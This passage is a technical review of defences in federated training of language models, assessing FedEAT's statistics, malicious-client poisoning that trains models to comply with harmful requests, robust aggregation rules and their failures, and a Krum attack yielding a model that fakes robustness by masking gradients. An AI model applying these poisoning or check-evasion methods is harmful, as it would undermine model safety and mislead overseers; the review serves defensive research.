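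Random sampling can also inflate the measured attack success rate. *TrustLLM* classes this test as a generation task, so it sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 1. A model can then give different answers to the same question. If it has an 80% chance of answering correctly each time, whether or not the question is altered, 20% of its right answers will turn wrong on the second attempt. The measured attack success rate will be 20% even though the alterations had no effect.

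At that setting, training can also lower the attack success rate just by making the model more certain of its answers. Asking each original question twice would measure how often its answers change without an attack, and setting the temperature to 0 would largely prevent those changes.

### How much 456 questions can tell

Some of the differences between FedAvg and FedEAT come down to a handful of answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual estimate of the chance variation in an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions:

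$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

SE is the standard error, and a range of about two standard errors either side of the measured accuracy covers the true value about 95% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 5.4 points for the 71 QQP questions and about 4 points for each of the other tasks. For the average of the four tasks, it is 2.2 points.

Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both, but some of it cancels if they answer the same questions. In the formula that Miller recommends, $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions:

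$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

Without that correlation ($\rho=0$), the margin of error for a difference in average clean accuracy is about 6 points either way. With $\rho=0.5$, it is a little over 4 points. The changes of 1.7 to 2.3 points for Gemma, Phi-3-mini and Zephyr fall well inside both margins. They would count as clear differences only if the FedAvg and FedEAT versions agreed on almost every question, with a correlation of about 0.86 or higher. Two versions of one model might agree that closely, but checking this requires their answers to each question.

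Mistral's gain of 7.6 points is larger than both margins, so it is probably not due to chance in the choice of questions. However, one unusually large result is less surprising among eight comparisons than in a single one.

Attack success rates are less certain still, because they count only the questions that a model first got right. For Zephyr, there are about 330 such questions over the four tasks. The standard error of its rate is about 2 points, and the margin for the difference between the two methods is nearly 6 points, or about 4 if the two rates have a correlation of 0.5. FedEAT's best result, a drop of 3.2 points, is smaller than either margin. The changes for the other three models are no more than half as large.

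These margins are probably slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They advise treating the sub-tasks of a benchmark separately, since questions about film reviews and questions about Dutch history are not drawn from the same pool. By that advice, each FedEAT task should be judged only on its own questions, which number between 71 and 133.

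The standard formula fails when the rate is zero because it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range in such cases. In *TrustLLM*, Llama 2 7B answered about 30 MNLI questions correctly and got none of them wrong after they were altered. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 30 extends to 11%. The interval does not show why the rate was zero, so one still has to check whether the model gives the same answer every time.

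None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Two FedEAT runs with different random client selections or a different order of examples would produce different models, and either could score higher by chance. A difference of one or two points between single runs of FedAvg and FedEAT can't show which method is better.

### A larger test and an older result

A more precise test was available before FedEAT appeared. The 456 questions come from the small development set of AdvGLUE, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The full test set has 4,674 altered questions for the same four tasks, and it has been available on the AdvGLUE website, with annotations and the original questions, since January 2024. Using all of them would cut the standard error of an average accuracy from about 2.2 points to 0.8.

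Small tests can also yield more precise comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) analyzes a coding test of 164 questions, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing two models question by question and averaging several answers to each question together reduce the standard error of the comparison to between 1 and 2 points. Averaging helps only if a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts.

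Older forms of embedding-space adversarial training have also been evaluated on the full test set, which is harder. The AdvGLUE leaderboard has August 2021 entries for RoBERTa and BERT, with and without the two methods that came before CAT.

| Model | Ordinary training | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50.2 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| BERT | 33.7 | – | 30.3 |

FreeLB made almost no difference to RoBERTa's score. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by about the same amount. The alterations did far more damage to these models than to Mistral because the models are old and the attacks targeted them directly. ELECTRA, another model of that period, scored 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on the altered ones.

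Still, the leaderboard is a useful guide to what FedEAT might achieve, because FreeLB's training is much like FedEAT's. If FreeLB gained a third of a point on thousands of questions, a real effect of similar size on Zephyr or Phi-3-mini would be too small to detect with 456 questions.

### Taking the two defences apart

Pang and colleagues also ran an ablation, training Zephyr with each half of FedEAT alone to see what that half contributed.

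| Training on clients | Merging on server | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | average | 17.6 |
| embedding-space adversarial | average | 16.4 |
| ordinary | geometric median | 16.9 |
| embedding-space adversarial | geometric median | 14.4 |

Adversarial training alone lowered the rate by 1.2 points and the geometric median alone by 0.7. Together they lowered it by 3.2 points, more than the 1.9-point sum of their separate effects. If these figures are taken at face value, the two defences reinforce each other.

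But the differences amount to roughly four, two and eleven questions. The extra benefit of the combination is 1.3 points, or about four questions. It is calculated from all four rates, each with a standard error of around 2 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the extra benefit would be about 4 points, three times the benefit. Because the rates share the same questions, the standard error is somewhat smaller, but probably not small enough to make the extra benefit convincing.

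The ablation uses Zephyr, the most favourable case, since its attack success rate fell most under the full method. The same comparison on Mistral would be more informative because it could show whether the adversarial training, the geometric median or their combination caused Mistral's large rise in clean accuracy and slight loss of robustness.

The result for the geometric median alone is also odd because the rule could affect altered questions only indirectly, for example by giving less weight to a client whose training had made the model more erratic. Chance more easily explains a difference of about two questions.

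### A median without outliers

Pang and colleagues report no malicious client in any run. The experiments therefore don't test the main reason for using a geometric median, its resistance to a minority of bad updates. They can only show what happens when the server applies the median to updates from honest clients.

In that situation, the geometric median may barely differ from the ordinary average, so FedEAT would give nearly the same result as adversarial training with FedAvg. If every client's model is equally far from the average, Weiszfeld's algorithm gives them all the same weight at that point, and the average is itself the geometric median. Honest clients that start from the same model, hold similar data and train for the same number of steps are likely to end up at similar distances from the average.

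How to read the "median alone" figure also depends on how many clients took part and how Pang and colleagues divided the training data among them. With only two equally weighted clients, every point on the line segment between their models has the same total distance to both, so the average is also a geometric median. With three or more, the average and the geometric median can differ, and they differ most when one client's data are unlike the rest.

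The four tasks also do not test how well FedEAT handles differences between clients, the third problem it is meant to solve. Testing this would require deliberately giving the clients different kinds of data, then evaluating the merged model on each client's own kind of question.

The geometric median could be tested directly with little extra setup. One could replace the updates from one in ten clients with large random vectors, then with the clients' own honest updates reversed in sign, and compare FedAvg and FedEAT each time. RFA's results suggest that the geometric median should do far better than the average against the random vectors. That test is weak, because almost any robust rule passes it, but passing would at least show that FedEAT implements the formula correctly. A harder test would use malicious clients that train on harmful examples and send updates of normal size.

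### Costs that four classification tasks miss

Each of the four tasks requires only a word or two as an answer. A model can stay accurate on such questions while its longer answers get worse, as happened with Zephyr under CAT. FedEAT trains on general instructions with full written answers, so the quality of written answers is the first thing to check. Pang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either, though it is less of a concern because FedEAT doesn't train on refusals.

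A benefit would also be most likely to show up in written answers. *TrustLLM* has a test that matches FedEAT's training more closely than the classification questions do. It alters each of 100 everyday instructions, on subjects such as travel and food, in 11 ways, by adding typing errors, web links or formatting symbols, or by swapping words. It then measures how closely the answers to the altered instructions match the original answers in meaning.

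The most robust model, Llama 2 70B, averaged 97.6% similarity, and swapping words lowered similarity more than any other change for most models. The measure has the same weakness as the attack success rate, since a model that gave one bland reply to everything would score 100%. But it would test FedEAT on the kind of task FedEAT trains for, if used alongside a separate rating of answer quality.

FedEAT also does not report whether the adversarial training made the models robust to shifted embeddings. If the method had little effect on altered text, the training may have been too weak to achieve even that, which is plausible given the ambiguities in the published attack. Or it may have made the models robust to shifted embeddings but not to changed words. Attacking the embeddings of the FedAvg and FedEAT models at several radii would distinguish these explanations. In the first case, a stronger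 attack during training might help, while in the second, the clients would need altered text among their training examples.

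## Malicious clients in federated instruction tuning

Pang and colleagues write that the geometric median significantly reduces the impact of malicious clients, but their FedEAT experiments included none. Other teams have put malicious clients into federated instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a shared model on instructions paired with answers. These clients follow the training procedure, but their examples teach the model to comply with dangerous requests. Their updates are ordinary in size, unlike the huge ones in RFA's experiments.

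### Six merging rules that recovered little safety

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) ran this attack on Llama 2 7B in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server drew three clients at random for each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat in some runs and from WildChat in others.

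The team then gave the merged model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common safety test. They counted safe replies once with a text-matching rule and once with a language model trained to judge safety. The table shows the percentage of safe replies by each count, for one of the two sets of harmful examples that the malicious clients used. The aggregation rules DnC, FoolsGold and Residual are new to this comparison. DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, while FoolsGold and Residual give less weight to clients whose updates look suspicious.

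| Merging rule | LMSYS-Chat: text match / judge | WildChat: text match / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 82.9 / 66.2 | 79.0 / 43.3 |
| Average | 43.3 / 11.4 | 30.6 / 5.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.3 / 13.7 | 40.0 / 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 41.9 / 9.6 | 31.9 / 6.0 |
| Krum | 50.4 / 16.7 | 39.0 / 7.9 |
| DnC | 49.0 / 12.1 | 45.6 / 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 41.5 / 12.1 | 30.8 / 6.4 |
| Residual | 44.2 / 10.2 | 31.5 / 6.2 |

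The six defences did not include the geometric median, and none came close to restoring the safety of the unattacked model. The paper's abstract gives a maximum improvement of 4 percentage points, but Krum gained 5.4 points on LMSYS-Chat by the judge's count, and DnC gained 15 on WildChat by text matching. According to the abstract, the attack can reduce safety by 70%. This must be a relative figure, because the largest drop in the main results is 55 points, from 66.2% to 11.4%.

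The attack was hard to notice in ordinary use. On LMSYS-Chat, the model scored 4.19 out of ten on the opening questions of MT-Bench both with and without malicious clients, so a server that checked only the general quality of answers would have missed the attack.

Ye and colleagues argue that the aggregation rules fail because honest and malicious clients produce similar updates. An honest client might teach the model to answer a cooking question directly and in detail, while a malicious client teaches it to answer a dangerous question in the same way. Both kinds of training favour direct answers over refusals. When the team compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the malicious clients did not form a separate group. Krum gave two of the honest clients a weight of zero.

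### A direct test of the geometric median

*FedSecurity* includes RFA, but its experiments with BERT and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used only multi-Krum, which worked well against a backdoor and against corrupted model weights.

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested the geometric median on a language model. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, which already refused most dangerous requests, with LoRA for 20 rounds. Twelve honest clients trained on medical exam questions, on mathematics problems, or half on each, and three malicious clients trained on harmful answers. All 15 took part in every round, so the attackers always made up a fifth of the clients, well below the geometric median's breakdown point of one half.

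The table shows how often the model gave a harmful reply to AdvBench requests, in percent. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.3%.

| Merging rule | Medicine only | Mathematics only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

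The geometric median was at most 3 points better than plain averaging. It was 4 to 9 points better on JailbreakBench, a second set of requests, but the model still gave harmful replies to 32% to 77% of them. The test covers one small model, and Li and colleagues note that the language model judging the replies is imperfect. Even so, these rates of harmful replies are far too high to call the defence effective.

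The geometric median caused almost no loss of accuracy here. The model answered 64.7% of medical questions correctly, compared with 64.5% under averaging, and 83.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 83.5%. With both kinds of honest client, it did 2.3 points better on medicine and 1.3 points worse on mathematics. These differences are much smaller than the losses in Li, Ngai and Voigt's earlier tests on image classifiers. The small loss of accuracy and the poor protection may both have occurred because the geometric median stayed close to the average.

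For example, suppose each update has 1,000 coordinates, and differences between clients' data add independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{2000}\approx 44.7$ apart. If harmful training also adds 5 to one coordinate, an honest update and a malicious one are about $\sqrt{2000+25}\approx 45.0$ apart, which is almost the same.

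With 12 honest clients and three malicious ones, the average moves by 1.0 along the harmful coordinate. Weiszfeld's algorithm reduces the malicious clients' combined weight only from 20% to about 19.9%, so the geometric median moves by 0.99. RFA's bound holds, but it allows an error of 2.67 times the honest clients' distance from the reference point, or about 84 in this example, and an attacker may need only a much smaller shift along the harmful coordinate.

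ClippedClustering limits the length of each update, groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. Both ClippedClustering and DnC blocked the attack almost completely when all the honest clients trained on medicine, so honest and malicious updates differed detectably. But when half the honest clients trained on mathematics, both rules did worse than averaging. The largest difference was then probably between the medicine and mathematics updates. If a rule removed six honest clients because of that difference, the attackers' share would rise from three in 15 clients to three in nine.

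Li and colleagues also tried two fine-tuning methods that change far fewer parameters than LoRA. With malicious clients present, typically 40% to 60% of replies were harmful, compared with more than 70% for LoRA in most cases. Unlike LoRA, however, these methods did not reliably improve the model's medical accuracy.

### When the draw gives attackers a majority

Ye and colleagues' sampling creates a further problem for any median. There are $\binom{10}{3}=120$ ways to draw three clients from ten. Attackers have a majority if the draw contains two of the three attackers and one of the seven honest clients, or all three attackers:

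$$\binom{3}{2}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{3}{3}=21+1=22$$

This is 22 draws in 120, or about 18%. Over 100 rounds, attackers would have a majority in about 18 rounds on average, and the chance that they never would is less than two in a billion. No median can guarantee protection in those rounds, because the honest client is in the minority. Krum's guarantee has a stricter condition. It requires more than $2f+2$ clients in a round to tolerate $f$ attackers, so with three clients it does not cover even one attacker.

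Later rounds with only honest clients may not repair the damage. In one experiment, Li and colleagues removed the malicious clients after about five rounds and continued ordinary training on medical questions, but harmful replies remained about as frequent as before.

Drawing more clients reduces the risk. With five clients per round, attackers have a majority in 21 of 252 possible draws, or about 8%. With seven or more of the ten clients, attackers always make up less than half.

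Client sampling therefore explains part of the failure in Ye and colleagues' experiments, and a fairer test of the six rules would include every client in each round. But sampling cannot explain why the geometric median failed in Li and colleagues' test, where every client took part.

### Repairing the model after training

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server fine-tunes the merged model after the last round, without trying to identify attackers. It trains for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair a harmful request with a safe answer, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer to keep the model useful.

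The team compared three sources for these examples. The table uses the same attacks as the earlier one and shows the percentage of replies the judge rated safe and the MT-Bench score out of ten.

| Source of the repair examples | LMSYS-Chat: safe / MT-Bench | WildChat: safe / MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11.4 / 4.19 | 5.8 / 4.40 |
| Existing datasets | 34.3 / 4.19 | 13.3 / 4.61 |
| A separate language model | 83.1 / 4.18 | 72.5 / 4.13 |
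| The merged model itself | 72.7 / 3.89 | 62.1 / 4.33 |

With the other set of harmful examples, repair using a separate language model raised the safety score for WildChat from 12.3% to 82.1%, close to the 69-point improvement reported in the abstract. The repaired models were often safer than models trained without attackers, so part of the improvement comes from additional safety training, which might also have helped an unattacked model.

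The merging rule made little difference once the server had repaired the model. On LMSYS-Chat, the repaired model gave 84% safe replies after plain averaging and between 82% (Krum) and 88% after the six robust rules.

Repairing a model can make it less useful. Li and colleagues tried a similar method in which clients with safety examples took over for the last few rounds. The rate of harmful replies fell from as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench to below 10% on both. But the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on mathematics, which was not part of its fine-tuning. A server should also check the repaired model for over-refusal.

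The server could use CAT for this step, since CAT trains on the same mixture of harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Running it on the server would also prevent clients from skipping the adversarial training. None of these experiments tested this combination. A backdoor with an unknown trigger could still survive if the repair examples never activate it.

### Learning to recognise malicious updates

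The classifier in *Safe-FedLLM*, called a probe, can find differences that comparing whole updates misses. It joins the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer into one long vector $x$, scales the vector to length 1, and computes the probability $s$ that the client is malicious:

$$s=\sigma\Big(a^\top\frac{x}{\|x\|}+c\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Logistic regression on the labelled updates gives the vector $a$ and the number $c$. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, labels would let the classifier learn which coordinate differs by five standard deviations in malicious clients, even though their total distance from honest clients is almost normal.

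*Safe-FedLLM* tested the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, again with ten clients, three of them malicious, and three clients drawn per round. Measured by text matching, 90.77% of replies were safe without attackers, and 51.73% were safe with attackers and plain averaging. Multi-Krum raised the latter figure to 60.19%, and the best version of the probe raised it to 91.92%. The seven older rules in the main comparison did not include the geometric median.

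In the best version, each client trains a second LoRA correction, called a shadow branch, which the server uses only for the check. In the main test, this version identified every malicious client and rejected no honest ones. It added five minutes to the original training time of 2 hours 35 minutes and doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

Accurate detection also solves most of the sampling problem. If a draw contains two attackers and one honest client, the server can give the attackers no weight and use the honest update alone. The server skips a round when the clients' average trust score is below 0.2. With perfect detection, this happens only when all three clients are malicious, which is one draw out of 120.

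The probe needs labelled examples, which is a serious limitation. It was trained and tested on different examples from the same four datasets, so its near-perfect detection is weak evidence that it can detect new kinds of attack. It also requires clients to start from the same LoRA parameters as its training runs, and a different language model may need a new probe. Clients train the shadow branch themselves, so an attacker who breaks the rules could train it on harmless data and the real correction on harmful data.

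Older rules also did better on Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of language model can change which defence looks best. The attack cut safe replies on this model from 97.7% to 60.8%, and DnC raised them to 80.6%. The two probe versions without a shadow branch reached 70.4% and 69.0%, while the version with one reached 97.9%.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens client updates without labelled examples of attacks. It examines changes in the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the model. The server keeps the latest changes from every client it has seen and calculates the median and typical spread for each parameter. It then checks whether the clients in the current round form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group closer to the stored median and averages that group's full updates.

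The stored record makes an unlucky draw less harmful. In the main tests, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and the server drew 20 per round, so attackers made up at least half of those drawn in about 23% of rounds. Screening began once the record contained 100 clients. A random set of 100 has about a 0.3% chance of being at least half malicious, and the chance falls to zero once the record contains all 200.

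The malicious clients in these tests trained on wrong target tokens to make the model predict text badly. The table shows perplexity for a small GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text, with similar data on every client. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1,243 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,243 equally likely tokens.

| Merging rule | No attackers | 40% malicious |
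|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,243 | 1,591 |
| Average with a limit on update length | 1,809 | 2,684 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1,485 | 1,751 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 |
| FLAME | 1,324 | 1,524 |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 |

FedLNS removed almost all the damage from malicious clients and barely hurt performance when there were none. The coordinate-wise median did worse than plain averaging both with and without attackers. When 40% of clients were malicious, FedLNS also had the lowest perplexity on BERT- and LLaMA-style models. It beat the next-best rule by 4% to 19% across the three models and two ways of dividing the data.

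These results provide little evidence about the geometric median, which was not one of the baselines, or about attacks on safety. The models were small, started from random parameters and still predicted text poorly after training. Training on wrong target tokens may also be easier to detect than training on fluent harmful answers, and the threat model excludes attackers who disguise their changes to the normalisation layers. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning freezes those layers, so a federation that uses it would also have to train them to apply FedLNS.

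## Other systems that pair adversarial training with robust aggregation: FAT, SafeLM and STRUM

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) paired adversarial training on the clients with a robust aggregation rule on the server four years before FedEAT. In *FAT*, they trained image classifiers this way because they wanted to know whether adversarial robustness would survive when the server discards much of what the clients send.

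### FAT: adversarial training on 51 clients

In federated adversarial training (FAT), each client alters part of every training batch with PGD and sends its update to the server. In the main experiments, the clients altered half of each batch, and all 51 took part in every round with equal shares of the data. Every client was honest, and the server used ordinary averaging. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of adversarial training on the pooled data.

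| Images | Clean accuracy: pooled / federated | Accuracy under attack: pooled / federated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 99.1 | 92.8 / 90.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3 / 88.7 | 80.4 / 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 38.6 / 35.6 |

*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) also reports that adversarial training loses more accuracy in a federation than on pooled data, both on clean inputs and under attack. However, averaging the adversarially trained models of two clients with similar data could improve accuracy under attack, so merging does not in itself destroy robustness.

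Training was much harder in a more realistic test, which used handwriting from 3,500 people, with 62 characters to recognise and three clients per round. It failed to converge when clients altered half or all of each batch from the start. Zizzo and colleagues got it to work by altering 10% of each batch for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The model reached 72.3% accuracy on clean images and 33.7% under attack, compared with 82.6% and 0% for FedAvg without adversarial training. Adversarial training on pooled data reached 82.1% and 37.2%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy came from federating the training.

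### What malicious clients did to FAT

The next experiments tested three robust aggregation rules, each with as many malicious clients as it was designed to tolerate. Of the 51 clients, 24 were malicious in the tests of Krum and a version of the trimmed mean, and 12 were malicious in the tests of Bulyan. This version of the trimmed mean kept only the three values closest to the median for each parameter. Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates and then trims those. The attackers sent either ordinary-looking updates meant to stall training or, against Krum, a model built to look robust when it was not.

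| Rule | Malicious clients | MNIST: clean / under attack | Fashion-MNIST: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 99.1 / 90.9 | 88.7 / 69.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.0 / 92.8 | 85.1 / 69.1 |
| | 24 | 94.0 / 46.2 | 70.0 / 50.5 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.1 / 92.7 | 88.9 / 70.0 |
| | 12 | 96.6 / 79.0 | 78.1 / 60.1 |
| Krum | 0 | 97.4 / 81.8 | 85.5 / 70.0 |
| | 24 | 88.4 / 0.3 | 77.3 / 4.2 |

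The robust rules, apart from Krum on MNIST, reduced performance only slightly when clients were honest. Malicious clients could make robustness collapse while barely changing clean accuracy. Under the trimmed mean, for example, MNIST accuracy fell by 5 points on clean images but by half on adversarial ones. The 46.2% accuracy on adversarial images was the best reached during training, and robustness soon dropped further.

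Bulyan held up best, but it faced half as many attackers as the other two rules, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do better against the same number.

### A model that only looks robust

The Krum result is the most worrying because the server could not detect the damage. A server normally tests robustness with PGD, which uses the model's gradient to search for inputs that fool it. If the gradient is close to zero, the search fails and the model appears robust even when it isn't. The compromised MNIST model scored 82.0% on this test, about the same as Krum's honest model, but 0.3% against an attack that corrected for the misleading gradients.

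Krum is especially vulnerable because it adopts one client's whole model. The same attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combine values from several clients. The geometric median, which FAT did not include, also combines models, so it might resist the attack too while honest clients hold the majority.

Medians lose this protection once attackers outnumber honest clients in a round. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 35% of them malicious. The server drew five clients per round and used a median-based rule to combine their updates. Attackers would hold at least three of the five places in about 23% of rounds. The simulated attackers waited for such a round near the end of training and then replaced the model.

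On MNIST, the replacement scored 95.2% in the standard PGD test, compared with 92.0% for an honestly trained model. On CIFAR-10, it beat the honest model both under PGD (44.2% against 40.2%) and on clean images (78.4% against 72.7%). A server choosing between the two models by these scores would have kept the compromised one.

The proposed remedy is certification, in which the server calculates bounds on the model's output for every alteration within a given radius, rather than searching for one harmful alteration. If the bounds leave only one possible answer, no alteration within that radius can change it, regardless of the model's gradients. At a radius of 0.1, the server could certify correct answers on 91.4% of its MNIST check images for the honest model and none for the replacement model.

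However, the bounds are loose. At the training radius of 0.25, the server could certify nothing for either model, although a loss calculated from the bounds was still 33 for the honest model and about 44,000 for the replacement. An attacker who knew the check images could try to pass the test on those images alone. The strongest such attack on MNIST stalled at 500 images after 72 hours, half the 1,000 the server had.

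Certification of this kind can take a few seconds per image even on small networks, so it is unlikely to suit a language model with billions of parameters. A simpler check is the unlimited embedding attack that Xhonneux and colleagues ran on their own models. If the attack fails to break a model, the server's operator should suspect a problem with the gradients before concluding that the training worked.

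Adversarial training may also make robust aggregation harder even when no client is concealing an attack. According to *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023), it intensifies the differences between clients. The geometric median's possible error grows with those differences, so adversarial training on the clients could weaken the server's defence. The paper treats malicious clients as a separate research topic and does not measure this effect.

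### SafeLM: one vote per parameter

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *SafeLM*, brought the pairing to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Clients train LoRA corrections, find each embedding perturbation $\delta$ with seven PGD steps, and minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(x)+\lambda\,L(x+\delta),\qquad \lambda=0.3$$

The loss under attack has a plus sign here, so reducing the total rewards robustness, which FedEAT's stated objective does not.

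Each client then compresses its update to one bit per parameter, sending +1 if the change reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of these values, which amounts to a majority vote, and moves the parameter a fixed distance in the winning direction. A malicious client can't gain influence by sending a huge number, but it can still change the result of a close vote. If 40 honest clients split 22 to 18 on a parameter, ten attackers can vote with the 18 and win 28 to 22.

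The table shows accuracy in percent on AdvGLUE and on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models. signSGD also sends one bit per parameter, but its threshold is zero.

| Training | AdvGLUE: clean / altered | ANLI: clean / altered |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3 / 63.7 | 62.1 / 41.3 |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 85.1 / 74.2 | 61.8 / 52.4 |
| signSGD with adversarial training | 84.7 / 73.8 | 61.4 / 51.9 |
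| SafeLM | 86.9 / 77.3 | 62.4 / 55.1 |

Most of SafeLM's improvement comes from adversarial training. Under plain averaging, it raised accuracy on altered AdvGLUE questions by 10.5 points, a much larger gain than FedEAT's or FreeLB's, and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.2 points. SafeLM's other parts added 3.1 points and recovered most of the clean accuracy. This is surprising, since they keep only one bit of each change, and signSGD did slightly worse than averaging.

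The size of the test set is also puzzling. Mohammad and Bayazıt count 14,177 altered examples over five AdvGLUE tasks, but the official test set has only 4,674 for four of those tasks. The fifth, RTE, seems too small to supply the other 9,500 or so.

The paper reports these results with malicious clients, again in percent. The last column is the backdoor success rate when 20% of clients are malicious.

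| Method | No attackers | 5% malicious | 10% | 20% | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.2 | 97.1 | 94.3 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
| FedAvg with Krum | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 23.4 |
| signSGD | 97.8 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 31.2 |
| SafeLM | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 6.8 |

SafeLM's accuracy fell by 2.6 points when a fifth of the clients were malicious, while FedAvg's fell by 10. But the accuracies without attackers are about 11 points higher than those on AdvGLUE, and they match those from a different experiment, which Mohammad and Bayazıt call harmful-content detection.

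### What SafeLM's "harmful content" is

The data for that task come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, which is used to test systems that detect attacks on computer networks. Its records are measurements of network traffic, such as packets per second, and the "harm categories" include port scans and denial-of-service attacks. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that they adapted the data to instruction-following, but their results for each category come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

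The 98% therefore does not measure whether a language model recognises harmful text or refuses a dangerous request. The table on malicious clients is no more informative about language models, and the experiments behind it may not have used one.

### A threshold that outvotes the data

SafeLM's formula sets each client's threshold at the median absolute change. If a client's changes to eight parameters are −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median of their absolute values is 2.5, so only 3 and 4 become +1. The other six become −1, which reverses the direction of the changes of 1 and 2.

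The same happens with any updates spread symmetrically around zero. Half of the changes exceed the threshold in size, and half of those are positive, so about a quarter become +1 and three quarters become −1. If the updates from 50 clients have no consistent direction for a parameter, roughly 37 of the clients will still vote to lower it each round.

The proof in the appendix uses the ordinary median of the changes instead. In the example that median is 0, so every change keeps its sign. The experiments probably used this version too, because a model whose parameters mostly decrease would be unlikely to learn well. If so, SafeLM's threshold is nearly the same as signSGD's whenever updates are symmetric, and its 3.5-point lead over signSGD with adversarial training is hard to explain.

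Clients encrypt each bit with the Paillier scheme, which lets the server add the votes without decrypting individual values. The sum is enough to determine the result. For example, a sum of +4 from ten clients means that seven voted +1 and three voted −1. But the published protocol doesn't check that each client encrypted +1 or −1. A malicious client could encrypt 1,000 and decide the vote alone, as it could with plain averaging.

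The reported upload of 14 megabytes per round can't include this encryption either. That size corresponds to one bit for each of about 112 million parameters. With the paper's 2,048-bit key, each encrypted value takes 512 bytes, so encrypting every bit separately would produce an upload of about 57 gigabytes. Mohammad and Bayazıt timed the encryption on 35 parameters.

SafeLM's ablation does not isolate the effect of either adversarial training or median aggregation. It reports accuracy, upload size, privacy leakage and the rate of invented claims, but not accuracy under attack. Removing the robustness module, which performs the adversarial training, changed none of these four measures. The 3.5 points of adversarial accuracy attributed to the module equal SafeLM's lead over a signSGD baseline that already uses the same kind of adversarial training. The ablation also has no row for SafeLM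 without the median.

The overhead table is more believable where it reports that seven-step adversarial training multiplied a client's training time by seven and its memory use by 1.85.

### STRUM: weighting clients by their own robustness

*Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents STRUM, a defence for language models that work with graphs, which are sets of linked items. In one dataset, the items are the texts of research papers, the links are citations, and the model has to assign each paper to a field. A graph network condenses an item and its neighbours into vectors, which the language model takes as input along with the text. An attacker can therefore alter the links as well as the wording.

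Each client's local training is normal for the first half and adversarial for the second. For the graph, the client follows FreeLB but perturbs the items' feature vectors instead of word embeddings. For the text, it replaces words with synonyms chosen to mislead the model and trains on a mixture of original and altered descriptions.

The server then merges the models with weights that depend on how steady each client's predictions are:

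$$\gamma_k=\text{average of }\cos\big(p^{\text{clean}},p^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad \omega_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

The two $p$'s are the probabilities that client $k$'s model assigns to the possible answers before and after an item is altered. The client measures both on its own held-out data.

This rule offers little protection against a malicious client. If four clients score 0.9 and a fragile one scores 0.6, the fragile client still gets 14% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. A model that gives the same answer to every input scores a perfect 1, and a dishonest client could report a 1 regardless of its model. The result is still a weighted average, so one huge update can ruin it.

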